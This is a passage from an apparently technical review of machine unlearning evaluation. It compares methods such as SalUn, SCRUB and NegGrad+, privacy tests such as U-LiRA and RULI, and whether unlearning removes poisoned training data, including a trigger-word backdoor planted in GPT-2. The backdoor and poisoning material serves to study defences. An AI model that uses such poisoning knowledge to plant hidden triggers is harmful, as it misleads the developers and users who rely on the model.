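| NegGrad | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
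| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.928 | 0.890 | 0.744 | 0.986 | 0.738 | 0.381 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
| Random labelling | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

Every score falls as entanglement rises, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that entanglement makes unlearning harder. This conclusion warrants caution because the untouched model's score also falls, from 0.944 to 0.759, although it is the same model each time. The difference comes from the reference, which mislabels 5% of the low-entanglement set and 23% of the high-entanglement set. The more entangled sets also contain more memorised images, with an average memorisation score of 0.39 at the high level and 0.08 at the low level. Each set does include images from the whole range of memorisation scores, as the researchers point out, but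 the experiment doesn't hold memorisation constant.

The entanglement score is also doubtful because it rates all three levels as less entangled than a random forget set would be. A random sample has almost the same centre as the rest of the data, so the score's denominator is tiny. For 3,000 images out of 45,000, the formula gives roughly 13,000, about eight times the "high" level. A high score also needn't make unlearning difficult. The sets chosen for memorisation score between about 15,000 and 33,000. The least memorised of them scores 21,134, yet the untouched model matches the reference on it almost perfectly.

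Relabelling methods did worst at high entanglement, scoring well below the untouched model. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored badly at this level because its model mislabelled 59% of the forget set, while the reference mislabelled only 23%. SalUn's retain accuracy rose with entanglement, from 91% to nearly 100%. This doesn't fit the plausible explanation Zhao and colleagues suggest, that teaching a model the wrong label for a forgotten image will make it mislabel retained images that are close neighbours.

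Damage to similar data is easier to see when the forget set is a coherent group. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes an attempt to remove "aquarium fish" from a CIFAR-100 classifier while keeping the other 99 classes, four of which are also fish. SalUn and three other methods reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to a very low level, but they also reduced it on the retained classes, especially the other fish. Fine-tuning and sparsity methods protected the retained classes but removed little. A random forget set can't reveal this pattern, because the data similar to it are spread over the whole dataset and a small loss on each example is hard to notice.

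### Two meanings of "hard"

For most methods, the score falls as the forget set becomes more memorised. The untouched model's score drops from 0.988 to 0.231, because the reference model labels almost all of the least memorised images correctly but only 23% of the most memorised. The two relabelling methods instead score higher as memorisation increases, and they are the best on the most memorised images, where the model should mostly fail. SalUn ranks seventh of the eight methods on the least memorised set and first on the most memorised.

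Fan and colleagues' "worst-case" images are the redundant ones that Zhao and colleagues find easiest to unlearn. These findings seem to conflict because the two groups measure different things.

- Fan and colleagues measure the reference's own error on the forget set, and zero error is the hardest case.
- Zhao and colleagues measure how far approximate methods end up from the reference, so images that the reference still labels correctly are easy.

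The two experiments agree. In the first table, the four methods without relabelling that have results in all three columns are closest to the reference on the optimised images and farthest from it on the reverse-search images, which Fan and colleagues call the "easiest case". The four relabelling methods are closer on the reverse-search images than on the optimised ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same two trends when they went from little-memorised to highly memorised images. The membership attack also behaved oddly in both experiments. After SalUn, it classified 96% of Zhao and colleagues' least memorised images as unseen, compared with 1% for the reference.

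Distance from the reference is the right measure for a privacy request, but not when the goal is to remove a behaviour. Fan and colleagues also tried to stop an image generator from producing certain combinations of subject and style. It stopped producing accurate pictures of randomly chosen combinations but still produced those chosen by optimisation, such as horses in the style of Van Gogh. That was a failure, because the aim was to remove the behaviour. Fan and colleagues suggest rethinking retraining as "exact" unlearning, because it does not make a model fail on the optimised images. That seems mistaken when the goal is to remove an image's influence, since a model can recognise what is in an image it was never trained on.

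*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) uses "easy" in another sense, to mean that the loss on the forget set rises quickly during unlearning. In one experiment, the researchers added random noise to the training inputs, which forced the network to memorise more. The loss rose faster when the inputs were noisier, and they conclude that memorised data are easier to unlearn. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding, because the loss on a memorised image may rise quickly and still be far below the reference's level, or it may overshoot that level.

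Relabelling doesn't always have an advantage on memorised images. On CIFAR-100, SalUn's score fell from 0.964 on the least memorised images to 0.538 on the most memorised, and random labelling's fell from 0.770 to 0.409. NegGrad+ came first at all three levels of memorisation, with 0.889 on the most memorised images. A developer therefore can't pick a method from the memorisation score alone, because the ranking also depends on the dataset and the network, which Zhao and colleagues changed at the same time.

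### Splitting the forget set

A real deletion request will usually mix redundant images with memorised ones. Zhao and colleagues built such a mixture from 1,000 images at each level of memorisation and compared three ways of unlearning it: all at once, in three random parts one after another, and in three parts sorted by memorisation, starting with the lowest. The random split is a control, because any benefit of working in smaller steps would appear there too. The tug-of-war scores on CIFAR-10 follow.

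| Method | All at once | Random thirds | Thirds by memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Splitting the forget set by memorisation helped every method, but random splits didn't help any of them. After NegGrad+ on random thirds, the model still labelled 99.6% of the forget set correctly, nearly the same as with no unlearning, compared with 64% for the reference model. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorised images alone, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorised.

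SalUn's first step makes the model fail on the least memorised images, which it should still recognise, and part of SalUn's gain comes from later steps restoring the correct answers. Reversing the order gave nearly the same tug-of-war score, 0.881, but the gap in the membership attack rose from 3 to 22 points. A developer would also struggle to reproduce these figures, because the researchers adjusted the settings at each step until accuracy was close to that of a retrained model, and a developer who had a retrained model wouldn't need to unlearn.

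Calculating memorisation scores also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training many models. As a substitute, Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in the right label over its original training. Images with low average confidence tend to be highly memorised (the rank correlation is −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100), and computing the average takes less than a fifth of the time that retraining takes. With this measure, splitting raised fine-tuning's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.731 to 0.927 and SCRUB's from 0.802 to 0.945. SalUn's fell from 0.859 to 0.737, so the benefit for relabelling methods is less certain than the first experiment suggests.

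Knowing the difficulty in advance is useful because many other indicators are available only after running the unlearning. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) makes this point about several indicators from earlier work on image classifiers, such as the number of unlearning steps an image needs. In *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of treating forgotten examples unequally to language models. They don't use memorisation scores, which they consider to take too much computation, and instead put more unlearning effort into forgotten texts whose embeddings are closer to those of the retained texts.

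### Later tests on chosen forget sets

More recent comparisons also find that no method is reliably good. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested 21 approximate methods in six scenarios, including random images, a whole class, the lowest-loss images, the highest-loss images and poisoned data. Even methods that had won unlearning competitions performed inconsistently across scenarios. Some of this inconsistency may come from poor tuning, because the team kept the settings from each method's original paper, and most of those papers had tested on random images or whole classes. But Zhao and colleagues did adjust the settings to the new targets and the ranking still changed, so poor tuning can't be the whole explanation. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also reports that the effectiveness of each method it tested varied with how strongly the model had memorised the forget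 set.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested gradient ascent, and a version that alternates ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, on different forget sets. They measured the results with KLoM, which is much stricter than average accuracy. On the most influential images, no run showed signs of unlearning at any setting. On random images, some runs of plain ascent moved closer to the reference on the forget set but badly damaged the model. On a coherent group drawn from the second-strongest pattern of influence, some runs of the alternating version improved the forget set without breaking the model. These runs used about a quarter of the compute of full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data. For the alternating version, the random sample was harder to unlearn than this coherent group.

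Standard practice has changed little. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework meant to make comparisons of image unlearning reproducible, can target either all images with a given label or a uniform random sample. For a label, it tests the unlearned model on new images of the same kind to check whether the removal extends beyond the training data. No equivalent set of new images exists for a random sample, so the framework tests on the deleted images themselves. Neither option lets a developer separate the redundant images in a forget set from the memorised ones, although the choice between using SalUn and leaving the model alone can depend on that distinction.

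## How much remaining trace do tests on random examples miss?

Most of the scores in the previous section are averages over a forget set. An average can match the retrained reference even when the model's outputs on particular images still reveal that those images were in its training data. Membership inference attacks are supposed to detect this, but a weak attack's failure to find anything is little evidence that no trace remains. An attack's results depend on its decision rule and on which examples the evaluator tests.

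### One rule for every example, or one rule each

A *population test* applies a single rule to all examples. Kurmanji and colleagues, for instance, trained a simple classifier on the model's losses for half of the forgotten images and half of a set of unseen images, then tested it on the other halves.

A single confidence threshold can miss a large trace because some images are much easier to label than others. Suppose a model gives the right label to an ordinary photograph of a dog with 97% confidence if it has never seen the photograph, and 98% if it has seen and unlearned it. For the dog in the lobster costume, the figures are 15% and 60%. A rule that flags everything above 90% confidence flags the ordinary dog in both cases and the costumed dog in neither, even though the costumed dog left a much larger trace.

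A *per-example test* uses a separate rule for each image. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) adapts one such test, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), into *U-LiRA*, which works as follows for an image x.

1. Train many models on data that include x, then unlearn x from each of them.
2. Train many other models on data without x.
3. Record the probability p that each model gives to the correct label of x, convert it to s = log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and fit a normal curve to the values from each group.
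4. Obtain s from the model under test and compute the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = N(s; μ<sub>u</sub>, σ<sub>u</sub>²) ÷ N(s; μ<sub>o</sub>, σ<sub>o</sub>²),

where N is the height of the normal curve, u stands for the models that unlearned x and o for the models that never saw it. If the ratio is above 1, the test predicts that x was in the training data.

For the costumed dog, confidences of 60% and 15% correspond to s = 0.4 and s = −1.7. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and the tested model's confidence is 60%, the ratio is about 10, which is strong evidence that the model was once trained on the image. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two curves would coincide and the attacker could only guess.

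### What U-LiRA found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They ran each unlearning method 40 times on every network, each time removing 200 random images of dogs. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these models to fit the curves and the other half for testing. Each curve came from 128 models.

Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the population test were both right more than 78% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. After SCRUB or L1-sparse unlearning, the population test fell below 55%, which on its own would suggest that the unlearning had worked. But U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the population test were right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time. The comparison also favored the population test, because its classifier trained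 on outputs from the model under attack.

The two tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a test that takes little compute may be enough to choose between methods, even if it understates the trace each method leaves. Other pairs of tests may give different rankings. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the choice of attack can change the ranking.

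The averages also hid large differences between images. Every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. After NegGrad+, the attack also did better on nearly 70% of retained images, probably because the method trains on the retain set again.

Hayes and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 they had written themselves: 100 random strings, 100 invented personal details and 100 false answers, such as a claim that the moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard. They then had the model unlearn one group at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at around 80% or higher for the personal details and false answers. For the random strings, it dropped sharply after two passes of fine-tuning on the retained examples, then climbed back as the model's loss on those strings rose above its loss on strings it had never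 seen.

Hayes and colleagues tried to remedy this by stopping gradient ascent on each string once its loss reached the right level, but U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%. Many strings' losses kept rising after they had been dropped from the procedure, because unlearning the remaining strings also affected them. Because of this cross-influence, described earlier, a developer can't set a stopping point for one example independently of the others.

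Researchers still use population tests. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an audit of CIFAR-10 models after a 10% deletion that uses one classifier for every image, trained with the help of a single extra model. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares methods on random deletions of 10% and 50%, also using one overall membership score. Part of the reason is the amount of compute that U-LiRA requires. Even the less compute-intensive version that Georgiev and colleagues ran needed 50 starting models, with 40 forget sets for each.

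### Testing the most exposed examples

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that even a per-example test underestimates the remaining trace if the examples are random. Their framework, *RULI*, contains two tests.

The *privacy test* checks whether an image x was unlearned or was never in the training data. U-LiRA takes its second curve from models trained without x that never went through unlearning. But unlearning also changes a model's outputs on images outside its training data, so RULI uses models that were trained without x and then unlearned other data. The *efficacy test* checks whether an output came from an unlearned model or from a model trained without x.

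RULI also replaces the normal curves with flexible ones that follow the recorded values. Hayes and colleagues had compared the two in an artificial case where unlearning gave the outputs two separate peaks. The test with normal curves was right about 58% of the time, and the one with flexible curves nearly 80%.

Naderloui and colleagues looked for exposed images by running ordinary LiRA on models that had not unlearned anything. They called an image *vulnerable* if the attack could identify it as a training image at a threshold that wrongly flags only one non-member in 10,000. In CIFAR-10, 627 of 25,000 training images (2.5%) were vulnerable, compared with about 10% in CIFAR-100. *Protected* images are those on which the attack does little better than chance.

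They then built five target sets: 600 random images, 600 random images from one class, 600 vulnerable images, 600 protected images, and a mixture of 600 vulnerable and 600 protected images. In each experiment, they left a third of the target images out of training and trained the model on another third, which they then unlearned. The table gives the privacy test's true positive rate at 1% false positives on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 1%. GA+ is gradient ascent on the forget set followed by fine-tuning on the retain set.

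| Method | Random | One class | Vulnerable only | Protected, in the mixture | Vulnerable, in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-sparse | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1.06% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 8.53% |
| GA+ | 7% | 3% | 6% | 0% | 22.75% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 4% | 21% | 1.59% | 18.48% |

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because they describe the same unlearned models. After GA+, the test identified 22.75% of the vulnerable images and none of the protected ones. A random sample contains mostly images like the protected ones. Only about five of the 200 random images that each method unlearned would be vulnerable, so identifying all five would add just 2.5 percentage points to the rate.

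The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because the results come from a single run and 7% of 200 images is only 14. Still, a target set from one class seems no harder than a random one at this strict threshold, even though it is more coherent. The one-class sets did score higher on a measure that averages over all thresholds.

The result for GA+ also depends on more than vulnerability. When the forget set contained only vulnerable images, the rate was 6%, slightly lower than for random images. It rose to 22.75% when vulnerable images were mixed with protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this is because these methods update the model using an average over a batch of forgotten images, and an average that suits the protected images is too weak for the vulnerable ones. When they sorted the batches for SCRUB by memorisation, the rate on vulnerable images dropped to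 3%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that splitting a forget set by memorisation helps. NegGrad+ is an exception, with a slightly higher rate on vulnerable images alone, but its accuracy on the forget set in that experiment was also 43.5 points away from the reference's.

Naderloui and colleagues used an ablation, averaged over ten runs, to separate the effects of the choice of targets and the choice of test. They started with their own implementation of U-LiRA on images from one class, as Hayes and colleagues had done, then changed one component at a time.

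| Test and targets | SCRUB | L1-sparse |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA, one class | 1.13% | 0.5% |
| RULI, one class | 1.7% | 1.37% |
| U-LiRA, vulnerable images in the mixture | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| RULI, vulnerable images in the mixture | 11.8% | 1.4% |

For SCRUB, changing only the targets raised the rate from 1.13% to 8.6%, while changing only the test barely moved it. An evaluator who used U-LiRA on images from one class would have concluded that SCRUB left almost no trace. But changing the targets also changed what SCRUB had to unlearn, so part of the increase may come from the mixture being harder to unlearn. The comparison is also limited because its starting point was a random draw from one class instead of from the whole dataset.

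The type of test matters even when the targets are vulnerable. In another experiment, Naderloui and colleagues placed vulnerable images as *canaries* among random images in the forget set and tested only the canaries. RULI's true positive rate was on average about 12 times that of a population test on CIFAR-10, and nine times on CIFAR-100.

The result for L1-sparse unlearning hardly changed, with 1% on random images and 1.9% on vulnerable ones in the mixture. However, the unlearned model labelled only 45% of the *retained* vulnerable images correctly, compared with 96% for the retrained reference, although its accuracy on test images was just two points lower. The method seems to resist the attack partly because it makes the model forget memorised images, including those it was meant to keep. The efficacy test also distinguished the unlearned model's outputs from those of models trained without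 the image 81% of the time.

### When random targets reveal as much or more

Naderloui and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as patches) fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. After SCRUB, the efficacy test was right 77% of the time on random targets, 72% on vulnerable ones and 71% on the mixture, so random targets were the stricter test of whether SCRUB matched retraining.

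The efficacy test compares a model that has gone through unlearning with one that hasn't, so it can succeed by detecting general changes in the outputs that have little to do with memorisation. This may be why random images did so well on it. On the privacy test, the true positive rate was again higher on canaries than on random images. The rates were 10.9% and 6% for SCRUB, and 6.3% and 0.8% for L1-sparse, so L1-sparse's resistance on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to the transformer.

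Random targets can also reveal a large trace if the test is strong enough. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) used RULI's attack but not its vulnerable targets. They removed random subsets, each a fifth of CIFAR-10, and compared RULI with an older likelihood ratio test that does not account for the unlearning step. The table gives each test's accuracy and a version of the tug-of-war score, where 1 means average accuracy matches the reference.

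| Method | Tug-of-war score | Older test | RULI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 50.57% | 50.00% |
| SCRUB | 0.92 | 52.23% | 68.67% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.90 | 52.09% | 70.01% |
| L1-sparse | 0.88 | 53.09% | 70.03% |
| Splitting by memorisation | 0.94 | 50.88% | 85.35% |
| SalUn | 0.95 | 51.87% | 92.38% |

SalUn has the best tug-of-war score of these approximate methods but the worst result under RULI. The older test also builds curves for individual images, so testing each example separately is not enough. The older test looks for outputs like those on images still in the training data, while RULI looks for outputs like those on unlearned images. SalUn trains on wrong labels, which probably gives the forgotten images outputs unlike those on either trained or unseen images. Zhao and colleagues' splitting method, which here applies fine-tuning and then SalUn, has the same problem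 despite its good average scores.

These accuracies are far higher than Naderloui and colleagues' figures for random images (51.75% for SCRUB and 48% for L1-sparse). But Xiao and colleagues removed 10,000 images at a time, compared with a few hundred in Naderloui and colleagues' tests, and the training and tuning also differed. The two sets of results therefore don't establish how large the trace on a typical random image is.

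Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called SALA, which estimates the output each forgotten image should have and trains the model towards it. Adding SALA to SalUn reduced RULI's accuracy to 52.15%. This is encouraging, but SALA optimises the same kind of output score that the attack uses, so a test based on something else would be a useful check. A version that estimates the targets in a single training run, instead of training many extra models, left RULI's accuracy at 55.97%.

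In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) give the strongest evidence against treating random targets as the easy case. They set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images, trained a model on a random half of them and then unlearned that half. An auditor picked the 3,000 images it could judge most confidently and guessed which had been in training. They used the number of correct guesses to calculate a lower bound on ε, which measures how far the unlearned model is from a suitable reference. The probability of any outcome can differ between the two by a factor of up to e<sup>ε</sup>, so they are indistinguishable when ε is zero.

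The 4,500 images were either a random sample or came largely from classes absent from the retain set.

| Method | Random sample | Mostly separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update, similar to influence unlearning | 142.5 | 10 |
| Alternating ascent and ordinary training | 100 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |

Random targets gave much higher bounds for two methods and slightly lower ones for the other two. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute the higher bounds to features that a random forget set shares with the retain set, which let memorised details survive. The accuracy figures suggest a related reason. After the alternating method, the model labelled 59% of the random forget set correctly but only about 3% of the images from separate classes. When a model mislabels nearly every image of a class, there is less left to distinguish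 the images it trained on from those it didn't.

All of these bounds are bad, since even an ε of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000. The gap also depends on the settings. The bound for separate classes rose from 0 to 18 to 66 as the alternating method's ascent steps became less frequent. The audit does not contradict RULI, because a coherent group and a set of vulnerable images are different targets. A whole class can be easy to remove without trace even when a few unusual images scattered across the dataset are hard to remove.

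### A fair measure or only a worst case?

RULI chooses targets that are easy to attack before unlearning, so they should be expected to be easier to attack afterwards too. Its true positive rate of 22.75% therefore does not apply to everyone who asks for deletion. In a request covering 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, about 25 would be vulnerable, and the attack would identify about six of those at that rate.

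Those six still matter for a privacy promise. Each person is entitled to deletion, and removing most other people's data does not help someone whose data remain detectable. Hayes and colleagues similarly describe privacy as generally a worst-case property. Naderloui and colleagues note that many highly exposed images are mislabelled or ambiguous. A developer might be glad to lose such images, but in medical data the equivalent could be the record of a patient with a rare disease.

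A more serious objection is that vulnerable images made up about 55% of the forget set in the canary experiment, far more than in a typical request. Naderloui and colleagues therefore reduced the share to 5%, between the natural rates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Traces still survived with SCRUB, where the true positive rate was 8.7% on CIFAR-10 and 9.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

RULI also assumes an unusually well-equipped attacker, who knows the training and unlearning procedures, has the image in question and can train dozens of similar models. Hayes and colleagues concede that such an attacker may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that when a method has no formal guarantee, developers should test it against the strongest attack they can build. Naderloui and colleagues acknowledge that RULI is not the strongest possible attack, since an evaluator could focus on the few most exposed images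 and repeat the attack hundreds of times.

Developers would learn most from measuring the trace on both a random sample and its most exposed members, in the same unlearned model and with a test that accounts for unlearning. The random sample shows how common the problem is and can reveal failures, such as SalUn's, that have little to do with rare images. The most exposed members show how bad the problem gets for people whose risk an average would understate. Evaluators can also create exposed examples instead of searching for them, as Pawelczyk and colleagues did by planting random noise in the training data.

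## Can unlearning undo poisoned data when every poisoned example is known?

Poison removal is easiest when the developer has found every poisoned example. The retrained reference is then the right standard, and unlearning has to get close to it with less compute. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples, and none could undo all the poisons the researchers tested. The January 2026 revision of their paper still concludes that these methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

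They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 10 passes on 25,000 IMDb film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. They usually poisoned 1.5% of the training data, which is 750 images in CIFAR-10. Each unlearning method could use up to a tenth of the compute of the original training, or ten passes over the images and one over the reviews.

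Earlier sections covered six of the methods: fine-tuning, CF-k and EU-k (here applied to the last three layers), gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. *Noisy fine-tuning* adds random noise to every update. *Selective synaptic dampening* (SSD) shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the other data, without further training.

The four kinds of poison have different aims.

- A *targeted* poison makes the model give a chosen wrong label to one particular test image.
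- A *backdoor* poison, used here on the reviews, makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a review contains a trigger word.
- An *indiscriminate* poison lowers the model's accuracy on everything.
- A *Gaussian* poison does no noticeable harm. The evaluator adds random noise to some training examples in order to look for its trace later, so it is a canary and not really an attack.

### The Gaussian-noise test

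For images, the test works as follows.

1. Pick training images at random. Add to each image x its own noise pattern ξ, drawn from a normal distribution with variance ε². Keep the correct label and store ξ.
2. Train the model on the data, noisy images included, then unlearn the noisy images.
3. For each clean original x, compute g, the gradient of the unlearned model's loss with respect to the pixels. It shows which small changes to the picture would raise the loss fastest.
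4. Calculate

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ ÷ (ε‖g‖),

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ multiplies the two patterns pixel by pixel and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

The score I measures how well the gradient lines up with the noise. If ξ had no influence on the model, I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the image and whatever the model. If ξ did leave a trace, the mean moves away from zero by some amount μ. An auditor who flags images with extreme scores then achieves

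true positive rate = 1 − Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − false positive rate) − μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

In one CIFAR-10 example, μ was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after noisy fine-tuning. At a 1% false positive rate, the formula gives true positive rates of about 2.4% and 1.8%, so an auditor could rarely be confident about any single image. The test is still very good at showing that unlearning has failed, because an auditor can average the scores of all 750 images. The average of 750 independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of about 0.037, so an average of 0.234 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

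The next table gives the results for 750 noisy CIFAR-10 images. The reference's rate is the value that theory predicts.

| Method | Test accuracy | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| No unlearning | not reported | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| CF-k | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EU-k | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
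| Noisy fine-tuning | 87.3% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning did not reduce the trace of the poisoned data at all. Noisy fine-tuning removed most of it and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while gradient ascent removed less and lowered accuracy by almost 28 points. SSD left much of the trace at every setting the researchers tried, up to the point where the model began to deteriorate.

Noise can't be added directly to text, so for GPT-2 the researchers added it to the lists of numbers that represent the words. The trace it left was faint to begin with. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned, the test found 14.3% of the poisoned reviews at a 10% false positive rate. Noisy fine-tuning lowered this to 11.0%, but the model's accuracy was then 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for the reference.

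Most of these methods pass the standard membership test, but so would a method that did nothing. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected only about 1% of the forgotten images even before any unlearning.

A single loss threshold misses small traces because images differ in difficulty, and U-LiRA needs many extra models to correct for that. The Gaussian test needs only one training run, because the noise ξ is independent of the image's content and the auditor knows in advance how the statistic I should be distributed if the noise left no trace. Generating the noise and scoring the model takes about half a minute.

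The evaluator has to plant the noise before training, so the test can check the method but not whether a developer has honoured a request to delete an ordinary photograph. Still, apart from the noise, the images are a random sample of CIFAR-10, the kind of forget set on which these methods usually look good.

### Repairing accuracy while leaving the target in place

For indiscriminate poisons, the score is test accuracy. The table shows CIFAR-10 models trained with 1,250 poisoned images (2.5% of the data), after ten passes of unlearning.

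| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, no unlearning | 69.62% |
| Retrained reference | 89.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 84.15% |
| CF-k | 63.80% |
| EU-k | 43.26% |
| NegGrad+ and gradient ascent | 10% |

Fine-tuning recovered 17 of the 20 points lost to the poison, 14 of them in the first two passes. SCRUB recovered more than 14. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against this kind of poison, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. CF-k and EU-k made the model worse, presumably because much of the damage was in the earlier layers, which both methods freeze. These poisons were unusually strong because the researchers set no limit on how far a poisoned image could differ from the original. They concede that such an attack may not be realistic.

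Results differed for targeted poisons. Fine-tuning again kept test accuracy competitive but typically failed to remove the poison, and no other method removed it completely. Gradient ascent reduced the attack's success but also lowered accuracy by well over ten points.

Fine-tuning probably works better against indiscriminate poisons because they make the model worse at classifying ordinary images, and fine-tuning on ordinary images trains that ability directly. A targeted poison affects the model's answer on one test image, and the retain set may contain nothing that corrects that answer. An evaluator who looked only at test accuracy would call fine-tuning a success against both kinds of poison.

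The evidence on targeted poisons is thinner than the rest, however, because the attack worked on only about 29% of the 100 test images the researchers tried it on. For the others, there was no misbehaviour to undo, so they provide no evidence about unlearning.

None of the six methods for which the paper reports results removed the backdoor from GPT-2 either. Its trigger word appeared in 355 training reviews and 58 test reviews. EU-k reduced the model's test accuracy to zero, probably because resetting the final layers ruins a model that has to produce its answer as text. EU-k had helped somewhat against Gaussian poisons when GPT-2 only had to choose between two labels, so a method's results on one task did not reliably predict its results on another, even with the same underlying model.

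### Why might poisons be harder to remove?

Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed two explanations and tested both on convex models, where the distance from a poisoned model to its reference is well defined. It is not well defined in a neural network, because the parameters vary from one training run to the next.

The first explanation is that poisons move the model further than ordinary examples do. A larger shift takes more steps to reverse, so the compute budget runs out before the shift is undone. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to CIFAR-10 features from a clean ResNet-18. They included 384 poisoned examples among the 50,000, retrained without various shares of the poisons, and added up how far the parameters moved. They repeated this with 384 random clean examples. Removing the poisons, whether indiscriminate or targeted, moved the model much further than removing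 the clean examples.

This fits the earlier finding that random images mostly have unrelated effects, whereas an attacker designs poisons to push the same way.

Work on neural networks offers some support as well. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) use the size of each training example's gradients during training to calculate its *privacy loss*, which bounds how different the model could have been without that example. For noisy gradient descent, they prove that the number of fine-tuning steps sufficient to forget an example grows with the logarithm of its privacy loss. In experiments with forget sets of 1,000 images, models also took longer to come close to the reference when the set's average privacy loss was higher. One of the three measures they tracked was the Gaussian test, with fainter noise than in the original.

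But the proof covers single examples, and poisoned data is a group of examples. When Sepahvand and colleagues calculated the corresponding limits for groups, the limits were too loose to distinguish difficult forget sets from easy ones. Their experiments also didn't include an attacker trying to make the model misbehave.

More passes helped noisy fine-tuning, lowering its true positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 2.0% after six passes to 1.7% after eight and 1.5% after ten. The rate for EU-k stayed at about 2.6%, which suggests that a limited budget was not its only problem.

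The second explanation is that poisons may shift the model in a direction that doesn't matter for fitting clean data. Fine-tuning on clean data would not reverse that shift, because it moves the model only in directions that matter for fitting that data.

The test used a linear regression on 10,000 artificial examples with 1,000 features each. The first 50 features vary a lot (variance 1) and the other 950 hardly at all (variance 0.0001). The researchers added 1,000 indiscriminate poisons and measured the cosine similarity between the steps that clean data would produce and the shift needed to reach the reference. This similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, was close to 0 for the poisons. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with clean examples, removing 3,200 of them to produce a shift of the same size.

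In this model, a right angle makes progress slow but doesn't stop it. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along a feature by about 1 − ηv, where v is the feature's variance and η is the step size. With η = 0.5, an error along one of the first 50 features halves at every step, while an error along one of the other 950 takes about 14,000 steps to halve. So the second explanation is partly the same as the first, since in both cases the developer runs out of compute.

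I would not lean on it too heavily.

The clean examples in the comparison all came from the half of the dataset that followed a second labelling rule, so they were a coherent group rather than a random sample. The poisons were indiscriminate, the kind that fine-tuning repaired best in the real network. The two results don't contradict each other, because accuracy can recover while the parameters stay far from the reference. However, the toy model doesn't predict which poisons will survive.

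The researchers conclude that an unlearning method has to use gradients from the poisons, but gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB already do and still failed. A method can't work out from the right directions alone how far to move along them, which is the missing-targets problem again. Neither experiment included Gaussian poisons, which barely affect performance and may not shift the model much. The results from the convex models make both explanations plausible for deliberate attacks, but don't show how much of the failure in neural networks they account for.

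### Flipped labels and visible patches

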